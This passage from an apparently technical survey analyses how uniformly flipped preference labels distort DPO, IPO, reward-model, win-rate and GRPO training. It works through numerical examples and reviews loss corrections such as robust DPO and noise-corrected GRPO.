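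| Clean preference p | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The margins are in the same order in every column, but noise shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. At ε = 0.2, a 60% preference keeps about 60% of its margin, a 90% preference keeps 48%, and a 99% preference keeps 29%. No target can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), because flips reduce even a unanimous preference to a recorded majority of 1 − ε.

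Liang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for DPO in terms of probabilities. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that flips move the optimal prediction from p to p + ε(1 − 2p), a distance of 2ε|p − ½|, and they conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant. DPO does meet the looser definition of noise tolerance used for classifiers, provided that the model fits every pair freely, because the optimal prediction stays on the same side of ½.

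In DPO, smaller margins keep the policy closer to the reference policy, much as a larger β would. But a larger β would shrink all the log-ratio differences by the same factor, while flips shrink the largest ones most.

These targets minimise the expected loss. In a dataset with one label per pair, a model that could fit each pair freely would push every margin towards infinity in the direction of the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. The average p̃ affects training only because the model gives similar pairs similar margins and so can't set them independently.

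### Margins that do not add up

A reward model gives each response one number, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. The log-odds of clean Bradley–Terry preferences add up in the same way. If A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C.

With 20% flips, the log-odds become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two add up to 1.97, not 1.32, so no reward function produces all three. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that flips bias the log-odds. The example shows that this bias can't be described as a change in the rewards, because Bradley–Terry preferences with flipped labels are in general no longer Bradley–Terry preferences.

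The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the logistic loss is lowest at margins of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58, which preserve the correct order. The model predicts a probability of 0.69 for each adjacent pair, compared with a recorded frequency of 0.73, and 0.83 for the outer pair, compared with a recorded frequency of 0.79.

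The compromise may reduce the policy's score only slightly. In the previous section's example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy scored 1.31 on the full RLHF objective and the reference policy scored 1.00. With 20% flips and equally common pairs, DPO's logistic loss is lowest at margins of 0.52, 0.52 and 1.04. The resulting policy assigns the responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.51 and scores 1.25. The flips leave it too close to the reference policy, but it still achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement.

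### When the order survives

If every pair is equally common and each response can have any reward, flips never change the order. Setting the derivative of the noisy risk with respect to response i's reward to zero gives

Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ p̃(i, j),

where both sums run over all the other responses j. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for response i if it meets each of the others once, and the right side is the expected number of recorded wins. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards have the same order as the recorded win counts. If a response has W expected wins against m − 1 others on clean labels, flips change this to ε(m − 1) + (1 − 2ε)W, which leaves the order of the counts unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is also the order of the true rewards.

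Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) rely on the same ordering in a proof about noisy preferences in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They compare every pair in a set of m responses once and rank them by the share of comparisons each one wins. Each share is an average over m − 1 labels, so its random error shrinks as the set grows, and the expected gap between the true reward of the top-ranked response and the highest true reward goes to zero. Their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model without flips. Uniform flips would multiply the gaps between expected win shares by 1 − 2ε, so the argument should still work with a larger set.

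Neither argument covers pairs that appear with different frequencies, and in that case flips can reverse the order. Take four responses A, B, C and D with true rewards 4, 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the dataset compares A with D, B with C, and C with D, equally often, and contains no other pairs. These comparisons form a chain with no loops, so the model can fit each margin freely. Clean labels give back the true rewards. With 20% flips, and D's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are:

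- A: 1.32, from one comparison with a true margin of 4.
- C: 0.99, from one comparison with a true margin of 2.
- B: 0.99 + 0.57 = 1.56, from C's reward plus a comparison with a true margin of 1.

B now has a higher reward than A, because its lead over D is made up of two moderate margins, which flips shrink less than A's single large one. The model still orders every pair in the dataset correctly and makes an error only when it compares A with B. If direct comparisons of A with B are added, B stays ahead until they are about 11% as common as comparisons of each of the other three pairs. With the sigmoid loss, any positive share of direct comparisons would be enough to get the order right, because the true order minimises the expected loss on every pair at once.

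This is consistent with the earlier result that a model able to represent any function of the pair ranks correctly under uniform flips. A reward model can give each response any reward, but it can't represent every function of the pair, because for any responses A, B and C, its margin for A over C must equal its margin for A over B plus its margin for B over C.

Preference datasets for language models rarely compare all pairs. In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, each prompt has 600 responses in 300 separate pairs, so each response appears in only one comparison. The comparisons are then linked through the network, which gives similar responses similar rewards. It is hard to tell from such a dataset whether uniform flips would reverse any part of the learned order, but the distortion is largest for strong preferences between very different responses.

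### The squared loss of IPO

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps DPO's margin and replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, ℓ(z) = (z − ½)². It gives each comparison a finite target, a margin of ½ in the direction of the label. Since y² = 1, the loss on a labelled pair is z² − yz + ¼, and the two risks are

R = E[z²] − E[yz] + ¼,

R̃ = E[z²] − (1 − 2ε)E[yz] + ¼.

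Flips weaken the term that contains the label and leave z² unchanged. As with the logistic loss, the noisy objective is not an affine function of the clean one, because the even part of the loss varies with the margin.

The effect on the solution is simpler, however. When a pair's margin z can be fitted freely, the minimum is at z = p − ½ with clean labels and at z = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) with noisy labels. With 20% flips, the margin falls to 60% of its clean value, from 0.40 to 0.24 for a 90% preference and from 0.10 to 0.06 for a 60% preference.

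The same shrinkage would result from stronger regularisation on clean labels. Let h = z/β be the difference of log-probability ratios, so that z = βh. Dividing the noisy risk by (1 − 2ε)² gives, apart from a constant,

β′²E[h²] − β′E[yh], where β′ = β/(1 − 2ε).

This is the clean IPO risk with β′ in place of β. Training at β = 0.1 with 20% flips therefore has the same minimum as training at β = 0.167 on clean labels. The equivalence holds for any set of candidate policies, including those a small network can represent. A developer who tunes β against a reliable measure of quality may cancel the effect of the flips without knowing the flip rate, although the extra random scatter remains.

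The noisy solution is a scaled-down copy of the clean solution at the same β only under the further assumption that, whenever the model class contains a policy with margins z, it also contains one with margins (1 − 2ε)z. The set of all policies meets this condition. So does the class of log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising term, if it contains the reference policy. In the log-linear case, the parameters of the scaled-down policy lie on the line segment between those of the reference policy and those of the clean solution. A deep neural network meets the condition only approximately.

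Under this assumption, flips do not change how IPO orders the responses, however often each pair appears. That order may already be wrong. In the example with four responses, IPO's clean targets are 0.48 for A over D, 0.38 for C over D and 0.23 for B over C. Adding the last two puts B at 0.61 relative to D, wrongly above A at 0.48. Even with perfect labels, the targets p − ½ do not add up across pairs, because they can never exceed ½.

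At high flip rates, the logistic loss behaves much like the squared loss. When p̃ is near ½, its log-odds are close to 4(p̃ − ½), which is proportional to IPO's target. With 40% flips, DPO's target margins are 0.32 for a 90% preference and 0.08 for a 60% preference. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as IPO's, while DPO's ratio on clean labels is 5.4 to 1.

### Why DPO often tolerates flips

Chowdhury and colleagues report that DPO is robust to noise in some scenarios but that its performance drops significantly at high flip rates. Part of the explanation lies in the first steps of training. With the logistic loss, the derivative of the expected noisy loss on a pair can be written as

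(σ(z) − ½) − (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

DPO starts at z = 0, where the first bracket vanishes, leaving the clean derivative multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The first expected update therefore has the same direction as it would with clean labels, and the distortion appears only as the margins grow.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, turn this idea into a theorem for a limited amount of training. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z). In their setting, every prompt has the same two possible one-token responses, such as "yes" and "no", and each is correct for half of the prompts. The model represents each prompt by an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and they train only the last layer, which turns the embedding into a response.

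The main assumption is that the embeddings form two clusters on a sphere, one for each answer. A parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated around its centre. With N comparisons and a uniform flip rate of at most

½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N/N),

the model's error rate on new prompts is at most c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²). Here c is a constant, and C depends on γ, on the angle between the clusters and on how long training lasts. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the error. It only has to stay below a threshold, which approaches ½ as the dataset grows.

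The proof has three steps. The first shows that the initial update points along the difference between the average embeddings of prompts labelled "yes" and prompts labelled "no". Flips multiply the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε, and with enough comparisons the random error is too small to rotate it much. The second step bounds how far the decision boundary can turn before training stops. The third shows that if the clusters are tight and far apart, almost no new prompt lies close enough to the boundary for such a small rotation to change its predicted label.

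The number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the same as for symmetric losses. This result covers only the share of prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer, so it is consistent with the shrinkage of DPO's margins.

The theorem's formal conditions are far more demanding than the summary suggests. If φ is half the angle between the cluster centres, cos φ must be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5. The centres must therefore be at least 157° apart, which is nearly opposite. The theorem also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these conditions require N to exceed e^24, or about 26 billion comparisons. The theorem helps explain the mechanism, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for datasets of realistic size.

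Im and Li also prove, without any of these conditions, that the expected error rate at a flip rate of ε is one minus that at 1 − ε, because reversing every label produces a model with exactly the opposite predictions. The expected error rate is therefore ½ at ε = ½, and its curve has an inflection point there. Near this point, accuracy falls almost linearly towards 50%.

### Experiments with separated data

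The experiments follow the theorem's pattern at much smaller sizes. Im and Li first trained linear models on artificial clusters in 512 dimensions, with 200 to 2,000 samples per cluster and 100 runs per setting. With tight clusters or more data, accuracy stayed close to its clean level over a wide range of flip rates and then fell steeply, while with loose clusters it declined from the start. DPO, IPO and SLiC all showed this pattern.

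They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over datasets of statements that do or do not express a behaviour. One dataset concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades. The distance between the average embeddings of the two classes was 5.1 in the first dataset and 18.3 in the second. Accuracy on the second dataset held up until a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the first approached a straight-line decline much sooner.

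Separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the dataset about safety precautions, the distance was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned 8B model. On both datasets, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flips and the 3B model was the least robust. Im and Li suggest measuring the distance before training and using a noise-aware method if the distance is small.

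These tasks are easier than ordinary preference learning because the responses were at most six tokens long and the model only had to sort statements into two classes. Comparisons between two long answers to an open-ended question are unlikely to form such clean clusters, so DPO may tolerate fewer flips there.

### Labels that differ without being flipped

Im and Li extend their theorem to labels that are least reliable near the boundary between the two clusters. The probability of the correct label is a logistic function of the embedding's distance from the boundary divided by ω, a parameter that sets the amount of uncertainty. Their Theorem C.2 gives the same bound on the error rate, except that an upper estimate of the share of unexpected labels replaces ε and there is a small correction of order 1/d. The correctly labelled prompts lie further from the boundary on average, so they still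 determine the boundary's direction. The formal conditions are otherwise the same, including the condition that implies billions of comparisons.

In the terms of the first section, these labels are weak preferences and the flip rate is zero. The distinction also matters for the experiments of Aouad and colleagues. They took the true rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, the label always favoured the response with the higher true reward. In the other, which they ran with the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

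The theory predicts that, when data is the limiting factor, the true reward of the selected responses grows in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with or without Bradley–Terry noise. The results followed this trend even when noise had changed a third of the labels. For best-of-n sampling with the smallest model, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variation across dataset sizes with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the 1.7 billion parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%.

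This is weaker evidence of noise tolerance than it looks. The researchers fitted each curve's height and slope separately, so a good fit shows only that the shape stayed the same. The noise could still have lowered the reward at every dataset size. The theoretical guarantee is also too loose to explain the experimental result. If the scale of the preference noise equals the standard deviation of the true rewards, the proof's bound on the reward lost at 300,000 comparisons exceeds 30,000 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more data before the predicted trend becomes clear.

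Flipping noiseless labels uniformly at a rate of 33.6% would have a different effect from Bradley–Terry sampling. On every pair, the option with the higher true reward would be labeled as preferred with probability 66.4%, so the logistic loss would have a target margin of 0.68 however far apart the true rewards were. With Bradley–Terry sampling, labels flip mostly on pairs with similar rewards, and the target margin on each pair is the true reward difference.

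## Uniform flips when a policy is trained on win rates

Every objective so far scores a margin z against a recorded label. A developer can instead train the policy π to maximise its win rate J(π) against an opponent. For each prompt, the policy and the opponent each generate a response, and a judge picks the better one. The win rate is the average, over prompts and responses, of the probability p that the clean verdict favours the policy's response.

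Uniform flips change each p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the average changes in the same way:

J̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)J.

At ε = 0.2, win rates of 60% and 55% become 56% and 53%. The better policy still has the higher win rate, but its lead shrinks from five percentage points to three.

This relation is affine for any policy and does not require the Bradley–Terry model or a symmetric loss. Each verdict counts as 0 or 1, as in the zero–one loss, but the win rate varies smoothly with the policy's probabilities, so it has a usable gradient. However, the flip rate must be the same even for responses that the policy only begins to write during training.

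### Preference games

The opponent can also be a policy in training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) looks for an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that the first wins. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this setup as a constant-sum game, in which the two players' chances of winning always add up to 1.

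Flips replace every probability P in the game with ε + (1 − 2ε)P. The two players' win probabilities still add up to 2ε + (1 − 2ε) = 1. Each player's best reply to any opponent also stays the same, because a positive affine change preserves the order of the replies, so the equilibrium does not change.

Suppose response A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No reward function fits this cycle, but the game has an equilibrium that plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. These probabilities depend only on the ratios between the leads over 50%, which are 30, 20 and 10 points. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the leads shrink to 18, 12 and 6 points, so the ratios and the equilibrium stay the same.

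The preference model can learn from noisy labels with the logistic loss. Flips distorted the reward models in the previous section because margins have to add up across pairs. A preference model doesn't have this constraint, so with enough data and capacity it learns p̃ for each pair, and the game on p̃ has the right equilibrium.

### The effective strength of the KL penalty

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the win rate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives one reason: a preference model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from. The noisy objective is then

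J̃ − β·KL = ε + (1 − 2ε)[J − (β/(1 − 2ε))·KL].

The expression in square brackets is the clean objective with β replaced by β/(1 − 2ε), as with IPO's squared loss. At ε = 0.2, a β of 0.10 again acts like 0.167.

Against a fixed opponent, training on win rates is the RLHF problem with response a's chance of winning, p(a), as the reward, so π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(p(a)/β). If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and win 60% and 40% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.10 gives the better one a probability of 88% with clean labels and 77% with noisy labels. The noise lowers the clean win rate from 57.6% to 55.4%. Lowering β to 0.06 would undo the change.

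In a preference game, each player's objective includes a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy. The same algebra applies, so the equilibrium with noisy labels is the clean equilibrium with β replaced by β/(1 − 2ε). The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and flips move it towards the reference policy.

### Verdicts as rewards in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. If each response faces a comparison response, the verdict can serve as its reward: r = 1 for a win and r = 0 for a loss. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response,

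A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

It is tempting to think that this removes uniform noise. Subtracting the mean removes the constant ε, and dividing by the standard deviation would remove the factor 1 − 2ε if every reward shrank by that factor. But the recorded rewards are still 0 or 1, and only their averages shrink. If s is the share of responses that truly win, the recorded share is s̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)s, and the variance of the recorded rewards is

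s̃(1 − s̃) = (1 − 2ε)²s(1 − s) + ε(1 − ε).

The flips themselves add the last term. In a large group, the expected advantage is therefore (1 − 2ε)σ/σ̃ times its clean value, where σ and σ̃ are the clean and noisy standard deviations. At ε = 0.2:

| Clean success rate s | σ | σ̃ | Expected advantage, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
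| 2% | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Uniform noise weakens the signal most on prompts that the policy nearly always wins or nearly always loses, and the factor is the same for success rates of 90% and 10%. With β = 0.10, the effective penalty relative to clean GRPO is 0.167 at a 50% success rate and 0.24 at 10%.

The change in weights can reverse the ranking of two policies. With large groups and no penalty, GRPO's expected update on a prompt is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√s), and flips replace s with s̃. Suppose policy A wins 2% of the time on one prompt and 70% on another, while policy B wins 10% and 55%. Summed over the two prompts, the clean objective is higher for B (2.31) than for A (2.27). With 20% flips, the objective is higher for A (2.77) than for B (2.70). The noisy objective still rises with s on each prompt, but it is not an affine function of the clean one.

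The reversal isn't obviously harmful, because A has the higher average win rate. Without flips, GRPO gives lopsided prompts extra weight because it divides by their small σ, and flips remove some of that weight. As ε approaches ½, σ̃ approaches ½ on every prompt, so all prompts get equal weight. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so uniform flips multiply its expected advantages by 1 − 2ε on every prompt.

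### Slower learning or a worse endpoint

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO without a KL penalty, for rewards with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ (a bad response gets 1) and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ (a good response gets 0). Uniform noise is the case ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = ε. They find that the share of bad responses still goes to zero as long as ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ < 1, so noise within this limit only changes how fast that happens.

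The slowdown gets worse as training proceeds. With step size η, the share of bad responses after t steps eventually falls as 4/(ηt)² with perfect rewards, but only as √(ε(1 − ε))/((1 − 2ε)ηt) with uniform flips. By these formulas, flips at ε = 0.2 make training take about three times as many steps to reach 1% bad responses and about ten times as many to reach 0.1%. A model trained on flipped rewards for a fixed number of steps can therefore end well short of the clean result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' code-writing models scored 14.6 to 16.0 when ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ was 0.7, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

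*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a KL penalty, repeated GRPO updates on noisy rewards settle at a strictly lower success rate than with clean rewards, though still above the reference policy's. The size of this loss depends on the penalty's coefficient β, which is 0.01 in the paper's experiments. Even at the highest noise level tested (ρ⁺ = 0.4, ρ⁻ = 0.5), by the paper's formula, the failure rate at the endpoint is below one in a million for a prompt that the reference policy solves 10% of the time. The measured accuracy losses, which reach nearly 31 points for one model at that noise level, must therefore have other causes, such as slow learning and random error in the updates.

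### The correction in Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 extends the factor derived above to general error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. Noise multiplies the expected GRPO gradient on a prompt by (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)σ/σ̃, and the Dr. GRPO gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. El Mansouri and colleagues correct for the noise in two steps.

The first step replaces the recorded reward r̃ with

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻),

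whose expected value is the clean reward. With 20% uniform flips, a recorded win counts as 1.33 and a recorded loss as −0.33. This changes nothing in ordinary GRPO, because standardising the rewards cancels any such rescaling. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, avoid the same problem by passing their corrected values to the update without standardising them.

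The second step of El Mansouri and colleagues' method divides by √Z, an estimate of the clean standard deviation. Z is the variance of r̂ within the group minus the part that the flips add. In a large group with a 10% success rate and 20% uniform flips, the variance is 0.534 and the flips add 0.444 of it, so Z is 0.09, the correct value of s(1 − s).

Small groups make Z unreliable. With 20% uniform flips and groups of five, the size used in the experiments, Z can take only two values when the verdicts are mixed: 0.11 if one verdict differs from the other four, and 0.39 if they split two to three. The second value exceeds 0.25, the maximum possible for a true variance.

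For Dr. GRPO, the method uses only the first step. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, as in all the experiments, the correction divides every advantage by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Dividing the uncorrected rewards by the same number would produce the same training run.

### What the experiments test

El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments all score answers individually rather than comparing two responses. One set uses a verifier, a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, and flips its rewards at known rates. The other uses existing reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, and counts a positive score as 1 and a negative score as 0. El Mansouri and colleagues do not say whether those reward models learned from preference pairs. The artificial error rates for correct and incorrect answers are never equal, so no experiment tests uniform flips exactly.

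With Dr. GRPO, correction improved final accuracy in all 16 main comparisons with artificial noise. It also helped in 11 of 12 shorter comparisons that varied clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy. It slightly reduced accuracy in the other one, which had the tightest limit and the most noise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correction raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 65.9% to 70.6% at ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, compared with 74.3% without noise. The largest gain with a reward model was from 52.5% to 59.2%. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck, but they come from a larger reward scale, which a developer could also get by tuning β and the step size.

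The results for GRPO are less convincing. The table gives the final accuracy (%) of the 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

| Source of rewards | No correction | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with flips | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra implies that the first two columns describe the same algorithm, so the 3.7-point gap between them in the second row is probably variation between runs. That gap is larger than any gain from the full correction in this table, and all the runs used a single random seed. El Mansouri and colleagues nevertheless take the weak results of the first step alone as evidence that both steps are necessary.

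### Flips shared by a whole group

The extra variance appears because each verdict flips independently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also studies errors that reverse a whole group at once, as when a script swaps the winners and losers for one prompt. Replacing every r by 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If each group is reversed with probability ε, the expected advantage is exactly 1 − 2ε times the clean one, whatever the success rate.

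They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, using groups of 16 responses. The reward again came from a verifier and was the share of unit tests passed. The best score on held-out problems was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 when 10% of groups flipped as a whole, and 0.864 when 10% of responses flipped independently. The last figure comes from only two runs.

Groups whose responses all deserve the same reward may explain part of the difference. If all 16 responses pass every test, neither clean rewards nor a shared flip produces an update. If each reward instead flips independently with 10% probability, at least one response has an 81% chance of being marked as a failure. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns this error into a full-sized update in a random direction.

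Both kinds of flip are redrawn each time the prompt comes up. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) instead studies wrong reference answers, which reward the same wrong response every time. Models trained on these answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data.

### Verdicts between members of a group

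Developers can also compare the responses in a group with each other. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares every pair and uses each response's share of wins as its GRPO reward. Averaging makes this reward less noisy than a single verdict. With G responses, flips add a variance of only ε(1 − ε)/(G − 1) to each share, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels more of the factor 1 − 2ε. If the responses have a strict order and 20% of verdicts flip, the expected advantages are about 79% as large as they would be without flips for eight responses, and about 87% as large for sixteen. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for sixteen.

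*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a scheme that takes less compute. It splits the group into pairs, has a model judge each pair in both orders, and drops the pairs whose two verdicts conflict. If the verdicts flip independently at a rate of 20%, both are right for 64% of pairs and both are wrong for 4%, so the error rate among the remaining pairs is 5.9%. Mistakes that the judge makes in both orders stay in the data.

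## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss to compensate for the flips. Noise-corrected GRPO rescales rewards of 0 and 1 so that their expected value equals the clean reward. The logistic loss has three standard treatments. Unbiased correction rewrites the loss, forward correction applies the flip rate to the model's predictions, and label smoothing softens the recorded labels. Unbiased and forward correction recover the clean target margin if the assumed flip rate is right. Label smoothing moves the margin further from the clean target, but it protects against overfitting.

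Our example throughout is a pair in which annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time, from a dataset where 20% of labels flip. The recorded label therefore favours the first response 74% of the time. The clean target margin is 2.20, but the uncorrected logistic loss gives 1.05. We write u = ỹz for the margin in the direction of the recorded label, which is positive when the model agrees with that label.

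### An unbiased estimate of the clean loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, look for a loss L that gives the clean loss when averaged over the flips. If the clean label favours the first response, the recorded label agrees with probability 1 − ε, so L must satisfy

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = ℓ(z).

If the clean label favours the second response, the same reasoning gives

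(1 − ε)L(−z) + εL(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−z). The coefficient of L(z) becomes (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so

L(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

Substituting this back confirms that it works:

(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = [(1 − ε)²ℓ(z) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − ε²ℓ(z)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z).

The equality holds at every margin, so the expected value of L on noisy labels is the clean risk R for every model. This is an affine relation with a = 1 and b = 0, and it doesn't require a symmetric loss. Splitting the loss into its even and odd parts shows why:

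L(z) = e(z) + o(z)/(1 − 2ε).

The correction divides the odd part by 1 − 2ε in advance, which cancels the shrinkage caused by the flips.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, and the corrected loss simplifies to

L(u) = ℓ(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is ℓ(u) − u/3. For the example pair at a margin of 2.20, it is −0.63 if the recorded label favours the first response and 3.03 if it favours the second. Weighted by the probabilities of those labels, the average is 0.74 × (−0.63) + 0.26 × 3.03 = 0.325. At a margin of 1.05, the average is 0.406. Both averages equal the clean risk, which is lower at 2.20, but the uncorrected loss had a lower average at 1.05.

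Chowdhury and colleagues apply this correction to DPO and call the result robust DPO (rDPO). They derive it by looking for a score whose log-odds are the same with and without flips. Their score for the recorded preference is σ(u)^(1−ε)/σ(−u)^ε, and the loss is minus its logarithm, divided by 1 − 2ε. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a true probability. For the example pair, it is 1.46 when the label agrees with the model, so the loss is negative.

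The same formula corrects a reward model's loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to rankings of several responses. Three responses have six possible rankings. If 20% of recorded rankings are wrong and each wrong ranking is equally likely, the corrected loss is 1.26 times the loss of the recorded ranking minus 0.05 times the sum of the other five rankings' losses.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) show that the corrected loss leads to an efficient algorithm if the original loss has the same curvature at u and −u. This condition differs from the one that defines a symmetric loss. The logistic loss meets the curvature condition, and it stays convex because the correction only adds a straight line to it. The hinge loss used in SLiC fails the condition, and correcting it can make it non-convex. At ε = 0.2, the corrected hinge loss has a slope of −1.33 for u below −1, −1.67 between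 −1 and 1, and −0.33 above 1, so it is not convex because the slope decreases at u = −1.

IPO's squared loss also stays convex. Its corrected form, u² − u/(1 − 2ε) + ¼, has the same minimizer as ordinary IPO with β replaced by β(1 − 2ε), so lowering β by this factor is enough to correct for the flipped labels.

### The extra variance

The corrected loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label. For a given clean label, it takes one of two values, which differ by z/(1 − 2ε). Flips choose between them with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, so they add a variance of

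ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)².

For a pair with margin z, label flips add a variance of 0.14z² to the corrected loss at a flip rate of 0.1, 0.44z² at 0.2, 1.31z² at 0.3 and 6z² at 0.4. At the clean target margin of the example pair, the clean loss has a variance of 0.43 because annotators disagree. With 20% flips, the corrected loss has a variance of 2.58, so it takes about six times as many labels to estimate the risk equally well.

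Chowdhury and colleagues give a variance of only ε(1 − ε)z², which is at most z²/4, for the loss before division by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division does not change which model has the lowest loss, but it shrinks the differences between models along with the noise, so the models are just as hard to tell apart.

Their main theorem bounds the error of the trained policy. In its simplest form, the gap in expected reward between the optimal policy and the trained policy is at most of order

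(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Compared with clean data, the same guarantee needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, roughly the same factor as for symmetric losses.

The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the flip rate is uniform and known.
- The policy is log-linear, with bounded features and parameters, and the optimal policy belongs to this class.
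- The responses sampled from the reference policy vary in every direction of the feature space. If they hardly vary in some direction, the data contain little information about it, and the bound grows.

The omitted constants are large. One of them is 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed margins. If margins can reach 5 in either direction, 1/γ is about 150. For a policy with 4,096 trainable parameters, trained on 160,000 comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped, the theorem bounds the typical error in the margins at about 40 times an unspecified constant, although no two allowed margins differ by more than 10. For deep networks, the bound includes a further term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing how the error scales with ε, d and n.

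### A loss with no lower limit

The corrected loss is unbiased when averaged over many labels, but on a single recorded comparison it keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the recorded label is right or wrong. At ε = 0.2, it is −0.95 at a margin of 3, −3.3 at 10 and −10 at 30.

The uncorrected logistic loss on a single label also keeps decreasing as the margin u grows, but the comparison's weight in the gradient, σ(−u), falls below 0.01 once the margin reaches 5. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight. At ε = 0.2 the weight never falls below 0.33, so every recorded label keeps affecting the model's updates, however well the model already fits it. In DPO, this constantly pushes down the probability of the response recorded as worse.

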